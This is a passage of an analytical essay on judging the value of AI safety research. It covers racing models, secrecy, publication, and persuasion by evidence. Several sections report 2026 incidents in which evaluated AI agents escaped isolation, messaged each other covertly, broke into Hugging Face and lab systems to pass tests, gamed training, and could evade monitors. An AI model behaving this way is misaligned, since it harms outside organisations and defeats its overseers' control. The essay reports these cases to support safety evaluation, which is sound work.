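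The upper limit contains α alone because it describes a firm whose rival races whatever the firm does. If the firm slows to the threshold for a moment, it loses profit growth of (1 − g)α and gains nothing from its rival, so it will slow only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that loss. When both firms slow down, each also benefits from the other's restraint and loses only (1 − g)(α − β).

The table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

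| Speed of safety progress, g | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hazard below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.24 | Above 0.24 |
| 0.6 | Hazard below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.12 | Above 0.12 |

In the middle column, both firms would usually prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits at the threshold for a rival that never stops racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Research that moves firms into this column makes pacing possible, but they may still need something else, such as an agreement, to achieve it.

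If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to an average called the effective hazard. When the hazard rises in a straight line, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms also race on if capability is already far above the threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

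Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide a new model from its rival can build a lasting lead before the rival responds. If the hazard is 0.06 and the discount rate 0.15, both per year, and α and β are as in the table, then by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing is possible when the delay before the rival sees the model is at most about one year for g = 0.5, or almost three years for g = 0.6. Research that lets outsiders measure a company's unreleased models could therefore reduce risk even if it doesn't make any model safer.

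### Raising the threshold or lowering the hazard

In the model, research that makes the threshold rise faster favours pacing, while research that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold favours racing. An ordinary estimate of the direct effect would combine these two kinds of safety gain.

Suppose the hazard is 0.06 a year and g is 0.2, so the firms race. A programme that raises g to 0.6 makes pacing an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the hazard is 0.10 and the firms are pacing. A programme that halves the hazard without affecting g takes it below the limit of 0.08, so they start to race. The chance of a disaster over the next five years rises from zero to 22 percent. If they had already been racing, the programme would have reduced that chance from 39 to 22 percent. An evaluator therefore has to know what developers were doing before the research appeared.

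Research doesn't always fit one category. A reliable test of whether a stronger model has the intended goals would probably raise the threshold. A way to limit the damage from a model nobody understands seems closer to reducing the hazard. AI control could do either, depending on whether it makes a stronger system safe enough to use or only lowers the risk from a system that is still dangerous.

Pacing firms also turn safety progress into capability. When g rises from 0.2 to 0.6, they develop three times as fast. The risk stays at zero because they stop at the threshold, whereas firms in the trade-off model accept some risk to get ahead. The pacing model is more optimistic partly because it assumes that everyone can see a sharp threshold below which nothing goes wrong. Real firms would have to estimate the threshold, and could pace each other above it. The model also takes g as given, so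 firms can't cut their own safety research when outsiders do more.

In a different model, the pace of development matters more than the share of computing power devoted to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing companies with the same companies under a common limit on the computing power they use to develop stronger systems. The limit lengthens the most dangerous period from 18 to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, cuts the probability only to 54 percent. These figures are for an invented scenario, but they suggest that research which makes a common limit workable could be worth more than its direct effect.

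### Sharing safety findings with rivals

Researchers usually publish safety findings, which gives every developer access at once. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to wait to publish until the work has made a powerful technology much safer. In their example, publishing the advance that lowers the danger from 21 to 16 percent would do harm. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states choose it over the riskier one. There is little reason to follow either suggestion when enmity is high, because the rivals will deploy their most powerful systems anyway.

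Keeping a finding secret also has a drawback. A catastrophe caused by one developer harms all of them, and a technique known only to a careful company does nothing about the danger from its competitors. If the technique is cheap, publishing it also spares the careful company from being the only one to pay for it. In the pacing model, both firms have the same threshold, which only widely shared knowledge could raise.

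For most findings, publication seems the better default. The case for delay is strongest when several developers are holding back a system and a partial fix would lead them to release it while it is still unsafe.

In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face all the danger its research created. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Sharing safety findings doesn't have this effect, because a company can still win by developing faster. In practice, companies publish capability findings late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

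### An experiment on falling behind

In all these models, developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked at what people actually do. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had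 chosen Unsafe, and reached its maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent if the winner had chosen Unsafe every time.

The results didn't support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was −0.03, and 0.2 is usually considered small. Participants' scores on a separate test of how much risk they liked to take didn't predict their choices either.

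The researchers added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others (d = 0.34 against the 60 percent group and 0.32 against the 90 percent group). One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regression support this reading. This looks like mild risk compensation. Even if everyone in the 10 percent group had always chosen Unsafe, their setback risk would have been only 10 percent. Participants with a 60 percent maximum would have had a lower risk only if they had chosen Unsafe in fewer than one round in six, and they chose it often. So people in this game offset only part of the reduction in danger.

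The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. But people in the same pair may behave alike for other reasons. In a model that allows for differences between pairs, a comparable estimate falls by more than half and is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

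The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. For a participant who had just chosen Unsafe, the same analysis suggests that a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Since Unsafe choices are what put a player ahead, it's hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of the players who get ahead.

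We can learn little from the experiment about how much competition itself adds to risk, because every participant had a rival. In the game, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Company boards have more information, more time and more at stake than people playing a short online game. The results give some support to the idea that competitors copy each other's risks, which would make an early unsafe release by one company more damaging. To be more useful for judging safety research, the experiment would need to lower the danger halfway through the race and measure how players respond.

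### Whether safeguards hand the lead to reckless companies

Competition could also make safety research counterproductive by changing which company leads. According to an argument from 2026, when researchers show that AI systems need more safeguards and no government requires them, cautious companies adopt the safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies ignore them and move ahead. The leading company would then be more reckless than if the research had never been done.

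The argument that a small delay could make a company lose its lead permanently assumes, among other things, that leads tend to grow, because more capable AI attracts more investment and helps its developer do better research. An evaluator could test this by measuring how long other companies take to match each new leading model. If that time is getting longer, a company that delays may not regain the lead, but it can recover if new ideas spread quickly through products and staff. The argument includes the concession that the top companies have had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

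Another premise is that stricter safety standards slow a company down. Meeting them takes computing power, a failed test may mean retraining a model, and a cautious company may turn down profitable contracts. The argument's author trusts this premise least. The best evidence would be company records of the time and computing power that each safeguard took. OpenAI's delay in the autumn of 2026 is also a partial test, since an evaluator could check whether customers and investors moved to its competitors. Safeguards may even help a company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, partly because companies can be liable for accidents and reliable systems are useful.

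The argument also assumes that a reckless leader is more dangerous than a cautious one. That is almost true by definition, but the size of the difference matters. Suppose only the leading company can cause a catastrophe. The cautious company has a 60 percent chance of leading and would then cause a catastrophe with probability 10 percent. For the reckless company, the figures are 40 and 30 percent. The total risk is 18 percent. If a new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 5 percent, total risk falls as long as that company still has more than a 48 percent chance of leading. To replace these invented figures, an evaluator would need outside tests of both companies' models at similar levels of capability, and records of accidents during internal use.

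The last premise is that reckless companies won't adopt safeguards voluntarily. To test it, an evaluator could list the dates on which each company adopted a published technique and compare techniques that take few resources with those that take many. Even partial adoption makes a large difference. If a weak version of the safeguard cut the reckless company's risk in the example from 30 to 25 percent, the cautious company's chance of leading could fall to 35 percent without raising the total risk.

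The argument also assumes that reckless companies keep going at full speed when a cautious one slows down. In Gan's model they slow down too, though only partly, and in the pacing equilibrium a follower catches up with the leader and then both hold back. Both results assume that rivals recognise the danger, and a company that doesn't believe in it lacks this reason to slow down.

On present evidence, the argument is plausible for research showing that developers need expensive safeguards, particularly if only one or two companies will pay for them. It is much weaker for research that makes existing safeguards cheaper, because the cautious company then loses less of its lead by using them, and the reckless one has less reason to refuse them.

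## Judging research that works by changing beliefs

Some safety research reduces risk only by changing what developers and governments do. For example, a team may deliberately train a model to misbehave in order to learn how such behaviour arises, or measure how well a model can break into computer networks. If developers and governments ignored the findings, the risk would stay the same, so the direct effect is zero and the offset share is undefined.

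### The chain from result to lower risk

Such research works only if decision-makers learn of the result, believe it and decide differently because of it, and the new decision lowers the risk.

In a hypothetical example, researchers show that AI agents can hide their actions from a company's monitoring. There is an 80 percent chance that the company's leaders hear of this. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that they believe it, and if they believe it, a 30 percent chance that they delay the next release. The delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 points. The expected reduction is

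0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.24 points

None of the links looks hopeless, but together they remove almost nine tenths of the benefit. Ensuring that the leaders hear of the result would raise the risk reduction only to 0.3 points, while doubling the chance that they act on it would raise it to 0.48. A funder may therefore achieve more by helping the company prepare a workable response than by paying for a more striking demonstration.

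A decision can also make things worse. Suppose a delay lowers the risk by 2 points in four cases out of five, but in the fifth it lets a reckless rival take the lead and raises the risk by 3 points. The average benefit of a delay is 1 point, and the expected reduction is 0.12 points. The evaluator should also subtract the benefit of anything the leaders would have done without the research, for instance if they would have learned the same lesson from an accident a few months later.

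### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a standard for the second link. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is if the danger is real as if it isn't. Multiplying the earlier odds that the danger is real by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

Suppose a company's board thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its next model will disobey instructions when it seems that nobody is watching. Researchers then succeed in training a similar model to do that. Their chance of success was 90 percent if the danger is real and, because they were trying to produce the behaviour, 60 percent even if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the board should raise its estimate only to 14 percent. If the researchers had instead found the behaviour in the company's ordinary model, and their chance of finding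 it was 50 percent if the danger is real and 5 percent if it isn't, the ratio would be 10 and the board should raise its estimate to 53 percent.

Whether the board acts depends on the cost. If a delay costs the company $100 million and saves it $500 million when the danger is real, it is worthwhile once the board thinks the probability of danger is above 20 percent. The discovery in the ordinary model raises the board's estimate above that threshold, but the deliberate demonstration doesn't. If a rival is close behind and the delay costs $400 million, the threshold is 80 percent and neither result changes the decision.

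A fair test can also reassure people. If the researchers look for the behaviour in the ordinary model and don't find it, the board's estimate should fall to about 5.5 percent. Before the test, the board should expect its estimate afterwards to average 10 percent, the same as it is now. A funder can expect the test to raise the board's estimate on average only if they think the danger is more likely than the board does. A funder who puts it at 50 percent would expect the board's estimate to rise to about 18 percent on average. Researchers can't keep raising concern for long by publishing only alarming results, because readers who notice will give the results less weight.

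### The Hugging Face incident

Events in July 2026 tested this chain. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and supposedly isolated the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found unintended ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find ways to pass tests they couldn't solve. They also got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

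Nobody had told them to attack either one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### How warnings fail

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its internal teams noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents going online without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

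Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of these incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months.

Staff may also see a warning but not take it seriously enough. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's models practise on simulated tasks called training environments, and the company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Research that reduces the number of false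 warnings could therefore be as useful as research that detects more failures.

People can also accept that a danger is real and still think the drawbacks of acting on it are too great. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Neither response shows how dangerous either government thinks AI is. Better evidence may help if the governments doubt the danger, but if they believe in it and fear falling behind, they are more likely to need a way to check that the other side has slowed down too.

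People who do act may still fix the wrong thing. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team closed one route they had used, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service. This repaired the fault the team could see but didn't stop the behaviour behind it. The evaluations then restarted, and by 8 July the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

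A developer can make the same mistake in training. If it trains a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have learned to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. To avoid encouraging evasion, Anthropic modified the monitor it added to its riskier training environments.

### The pauses and the calls for pacing

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

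OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered, and acknowledged that the changes caused long delays to its research.

Anthropic paused outside groups' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

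In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

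Outsiders haven't confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

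The companies also began to call for slower development across the industry. Anthropic wanted a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace themselves together "as soon as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown behaviour that could do far more damage in a stronger system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace development.

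Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed. In November, Amodei also proposed principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary actions towards them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

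Amodei hopes that Anthropic can lead other companies to adopt better practices by competing with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi objects that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that this strategy also encourages everyone to develop AI faster.

Statements like these are weak evidence that a company's leaders have changed their minds, particularly when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was. The pauses are better evidence because the companies lost time and money by pausing. But the pauses were short, and nobody has measured how much they reduced the probability of catastrophe. An evaluator would have to estimate the reduction from what the companies learned and which safeguards they kept.

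### Warnings from accidents and warnings from research

An accident at one company can quickly change what another does. Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its accident, and says the disclosure prompted the review. The evidence of cause and effect is unusually clear because the timing fits and Anthropic gives the reason itself. The accident also led Alabama's attorney general to subpoena OpenAI and other states to ask it to preserve documents.

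That influence depends on disclosure. Without the public disclosure in July, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so others could learn from the incident. OpenAI published a technical report in late August.

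Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments because several things usually go wrong at once. In Anthropic's case, someone had left internet access open, the instructions told the model it had no access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic also thinks the model was reckless and may have explained away signs that the systems were real. A reader who doubts that AI is dangerous can blame the whole episode on careless staff.

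Research can separate these causes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

The comparison is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave dangerously elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary models will do so, because the researchers chose the flawed environments on purpose. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

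Tests can also miss problems that an accident later exposes. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, although it had described both kinds of failure in earlier reports on its models. It has since added tests aimed at the problem, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

But developers do act on measurements without waiting for an accident. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that one of its models was learning to game its training, and discarded three days of work on that model. In April, after further problems, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Few people outside the company would have noticed either decision at the time, so an evaluator who looks only at public reactions will underestimate what research achieves.

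Anthropic also raised its stated rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that Anthropic's own evidence contributed to the change. But Anthropic published the report a month later, so the incident may also have influenced it.

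OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the accident and because of preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It stopped much of its research activity straight after the accident, and added monitoring to all tool use by Astra after assessing the model's abilities on 7 August. But it did not say which reason led to the two-week training pause, so the pause should not be credited entirely to either the accident or the assessment.

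### The awareness feedback

If warning signs lead people to do more about safety, preventing them may lead people to do less. According to an argument from September 2026, this happens through a feedback loop. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort removes the warning signs, awareness falls, and the effort falls with it.

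The process keeps effort at a level that seems adequate for the failures people can see. That level may be far too low for failures they can't see, such as a model that only pretends to have the right goals.

This differs from the commercial argument that companies would have done the same work anyway. Here, even work that nobody else would have done can lose its value later, because it prevents the failures that would have led others to act.

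A simple version shows how much depends on the strength of the reaction. Let D be the effort needed to prevent every visible failure, E the effort of companies and governments, and x the effort of outside researchers. The remaining failures are

W = D − E − x

Suppose companies and governments respond in proportion to the failures they see, so that E = aW. Substituting and solving for W gives

W = (D − x)/(1 + a)

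and total effort is

E + x = (aD + x)/(1 + a)

If there would be D = 100 units of failure with no safety effort, each unit of effort prevents one unit of failure, and companies and governments make a = 4 units of effort for each unit of failure that remains, then without outside work they make 80 units of effort and 20 units of failure remain. When outsiders add 10 units of effort, failures fall to 18, so companies and governments cut their own effort to 72, and total effort rises by only 2. The cuts offset a/(1 + a) of the outside work, which is 0.8 here and would be one third with a weaker reaction of a = 0.5. In this version, the offset becomes complete only if the reaction is infinitely strong.

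Real reactions are slower and less regular. A large failure can appear suddenly after small ones go unnoticed, and governments may do too much or too little. More capable AI systems also need more safety effort. On this view, OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up with its models, which made something like the Hugging Face incident more likely.

Over the summer, visible failures were followed by pauses, monitoring and stricter security, which fits the first half of the cycle. Much less evidence supports the second half. Companies ended their pauses, but OpenAI resumed with internet access blocked and announced lasting changes to its monitoring. An evaluator could test the argument by checking whether OpenAI still has those measures in place after a year without a serious incident.

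Some research should avoid the feedback because it doesn't change how many failures people see. Examples include ways to verify an AI treaty and alignment methods intended only for much stronger systems.

### Whether fixing visible failures can do harm

The argument also holds that the feedback can work only until AI systems can take over, because after that a failure may be the catastrophe itself instead of a warning. Someone who expects safety to be inadequate by then may hope that a large but survivable incident happens first and leads to a treaty. Work that prevents the incident could then be slightly harmful as well as useless, though this conclusion is more disputed.

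The argument's author thinks any such harm would be small, partly because neglecting safety could also produce smaller, earlier failures that lead companies to prevent the large one. The author advises charities to favor policy work and ways to verify treaties when deciding where to spend their money, and does not propose causing accidents.

A fix for current systems can raise the probability of catastrophe if its only effect is to make a warning less likely, and that warning might have led to a treaty that reduces risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent without a treaty and 10 percent with one. A treaty can only follow a large warning, which has a 30 percent chance of happening and would lead to a treaty one time in five. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 24.1 percent. If the fix lowers the chance of the warning to 20 percent,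 the probability of catastrophe rises to 24.4 percent.

But the fix does more good than harm if it also reduces the danger from later systems by more than about 1.2 percent. If a large warning had an 80 percent chance of leading to a treaty, the fix would have to reduce the later danger by more than about 5.3 percent to do more good than harm. The conclusion therefore depends on how reliably a warning produces good policy, and on the fix having almost no effect on stronger systems.

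Fixes may carry over to later systems. Anthropic's experiment suggests that flawed training environments can cause both minor cheating and more serious attacks, so repairing them may address a cause of later failures as well as the visible ones. We don't know whether the same repair would work on a system capable of taking over. A patch for one software flaw probably carries over much less.

Incidents also hurt people, even when they fall far short of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained private data and credentials, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An incident large enough to produce a treaty would probably do much more damage. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

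The warning might also come too late. Suppose a large incident is equally likely at any time in the three years before AI systems become able to take over, and a treaty takes 18 months to agree on and put into effect. The incident would then have a 50% chance of coming too late for the treaty, even if every government responded at once. Nobody knows when the period will end, so waiting for a clearer warning is risky.

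Leaving a known fault in place also raises an ethical problem. A developer that did so in the hope that an accident would change people's minds would be using the victims to make a political point without their consent. A funder that merely chooses another project has done nothing comparable, since no funder can pay for every repair. But if the funder knows of a serious fault and withholds help because it wants an accident, it shares much of the developer's responsibility. If people found out that either had done this, they would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

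Developers can often avoid the choice by fixing a fault and publishing a full account of it. Some of the trade-off remains, because a published account would probably cause less alarm than a large accident. Still, the argument supports funding disclosure and preparation for future incidents more than it supports leaving failures unfixed. Its author suggests, for example, that countries might have prepared better for pandemics if well-funded groups had been campaigning for this before Covid-19.

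### Experiments on persuasion by evidence

All of this assumes that evidence of misbehaviour changes what people believe. No published randomised experiment appears to have tested this directly on the public, AI researchers or officials, so there is no effect size to use for this step in the chain.

The closest experiments tested how people respond to claims about danger, not to evidence for it. Neuroscience News reported on three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. People remained much more worried about immediate harms. The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

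Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) studied how people react to ordinary AI mistakes. Their 364 participants judged an AI classifier used for military security or social media moderation. The classifier either made no errors or made errors of high or low severity at the beginning, at the end or at random points. Trust depended on the classifier's accuracy and on the timing and severity of its errors. Reactions to AI misbehaviour might also depend on timing and severity, but someone who trusts a classifier less hasn't necessarily become more worried about losing control of AI.

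Non-experimental evidence is mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings by authority figures had increased public interest in AI regulation, and argued that talking directly about human extinction may be a poor way to mobilise people. The paper predates the Hugging Face incident, which gave campaigners a concrete example.

The example may be more persuasive. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that all these groups responded well to a case for safety rules that began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face incident and ended with future catastrophe.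 There was no randomised comparison, and the incident was only one part of the message, so the result can't show how much the incident contributed or whether anyone's opinion lasted beyond the session.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about a real case of AI misbehaviour, a failure that researchers produced deliberately, an expert's warning without evidence, or an unrelated subject. Researchers would ask participants about their beliefs and the policies they support, then ask again some weeks later. If half of the comparison group supported a policy, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point increase.

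Public surveys can recruit that many people, but few studies could recruit that many officials. With 100 officials in each of two groups, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Researchers would learn more by asking each official for a number, such as how many months of delay they would accept, both before and after reading the evidence.

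## Tracing changes in behaviour back to research

Experiments can measure what people say they would do after reading a finding, but an evaluator has to investigate particular past decisions to learn whether a finding changed what a company or government did.

### From a decision to its causes

The evaluator starts with a claim about one decision that can be checked, such as "OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026". "OpenAI became more careful in 2026" is too vague to trace. The next step is to find out when the company made the decision, which may be weeks before it announced anything. Research can't have influenced people who learned of it after they had decided. The evaluator then lists rival explanations, such as an accident, a lawsuit or a shortage of computing power, and looks for evidence that would be surprising if the research had played no part.

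Political scientists call this process tracing. They use it to explain single events, such as the outbreak of a war, that have too few similar cases for statistical analysis. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests by how likely a piece of evidence would be if an explanation were right and how likely it would be if the explanation were wrong. Later writers, including Andrew Bennett, connected the tests to Bayes' rule. The table uses invented probabilities, including the evaluator's initial estimate of 25 percent that the research contributed to the decision.

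| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the research contributed | Chance if it didn't | Estimate if found | Estimate if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 83% | 19% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 94% | 2% |

A typical hoop test is whether the company's leaders had seen the finding before they decided. If they hadn't, the research almost certainly didn't influence them directly, but having seen it proves little, because leaders see many findings. A smoking gun might be a memo cancelling a release because of the finding. Companies rarely let outsiders see such memos, so not having one is hardly evidence that the research had no influence. Doubly decisive evidence might be a full record of the board's votes before and after a briefing on the finding.

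Most of what an evaluator can collect is straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a speech in which a company's head of safety praises the research. Four independent pieces of such evidence, each as strong as the table assumes, would raise the estimate from 25 to 63 percent. Four news articles based on the same interview would count as only one piece, because they share a source.

Contribution analysis covers the whole chain from a programme to its result. John Mayne, who worked at Canada's national audit office, developed it for public programmes that are one of many influences on a result. The evaluator describes how the programme was supposed to work, gathers evidence for each link, and writes an account that includes its weak points. The evaluator then looks for more evidence on those points and revises the account. Mayne accepts that a programme contributed if the chain is plausible, the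 programme was carried out as planned, the evidence confirms the links, and the evaluator has considered other influences.

The two methods work well together because process tracing can test each link in the chain. Neither measures the size of the effect. A finding that brought a decision forward by one week contributed to it, but may have reduced the risk very little. It's also easy to write a convincing story of influence once the outcome is known. A research team can guard against this by writing down at the start which decisions it hopes to influence, what traces of influence it expects to find, and what evidence would suggest it had none.

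### Traces from weak to strong

The table ranks the traces that research commonly leaves, starting with the weakest.

| Trace | What it suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A policy document cites the research | An official or adviser knew of it | Whether it affected the policy |
| A developer mentions it in a safety report | The developer's staff knew of it | Whether anyone acted on it |
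| A developer adopts the method | The developer changed its practice | Whether it would have used something similar anyway |
| A rule names the method | Several developers may have to use it | Whether regulators enforce the rule |
| A developer delays or cancels a release because of a finding | The developer gave up something valuable | Whether other pressures would have had the same effect |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, contains an example of a mention and one of an adopted method. The UK AI Security Institute had given Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. OpenAI published these results on the day it released the model.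 The mention shows that OpenAI knew about the finding, but not that OpenAI changed anything because of it.

OpenAI also adapted ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking problems. It took some of the hardest ones and planted an easier target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding infrastructure. This is stronger evidence of influence than a mention, because OpenAI's staff spent time building on the academics' work. Still, they could probably have used another set of problems. They built the test after the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had been attempting difficult ExploitGym problems, so the test was partly a result of that incident.

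The ranking holds only if the evidence is equally good at each level. A cancelled release with no known reason is weaker evidence of research's influence than a method whose adoption the developer has documented in detail.

### What citation databases show and miss

Citations are the easiest trace to count. Overton is a database of policy documents, including government reports and think-tank publications, that records the research they cite. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 17.5 million of these documents and found that only 7.7 percent cited any scholarly work, while 10.6 percent cited other policy documents. The shares varied considerably by year, country, language, subject and type of source, so a difference in citation rates between two research fields may only reflect which documents Overton covers.

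A missing citation is very weak evidence that officials ignored a paper. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of citing a paper that changed their minds, and a 5 percent chance of citing it to support a decision they had already made. Finding a citation doubles the odds that the paper had an influence, while finding none lowers them by about 5 percent.

Citation counts may also miss much of the influence of AI safety research, because safety researchers often publish preprints, blog posts or company reports. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found that AI policy documents mostly cite prominent journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

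Citations also depend on who wrote the research. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) examines papers cited by intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization. In climate modelling, it compares 2,450 papers by the scientists these organisations cite most with papers on nearly identical topics by other scientists. The organisations had cited 50.1 percent of the papers by the most-cited scientists and 28.1 percent of the others. The gap may reflect personal connections, or differences in quality that matching by topic can't remove.

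This bias may be smaller in AI, where influence is less concentrated. Asatani and colleagues found that 3.5 percent of the scientists in data science and AI accounted for 30 percent of the cited papers, compared with 0.62 percent in climate modelling. But they didn't compare matched papers in AI.

Following indirect citations doesn't help much to identify the research that mattered, because they link almost every paper to policy. Intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71 percent of papers published since 2015, but 93.3 percent were connected to a policy document through a chain of other papers. Citations are also slow to appear. Papers typically received their first policy citation after one to two years, whereas OpenAI planned, cancelled and replaced a model within a few months in 2026.

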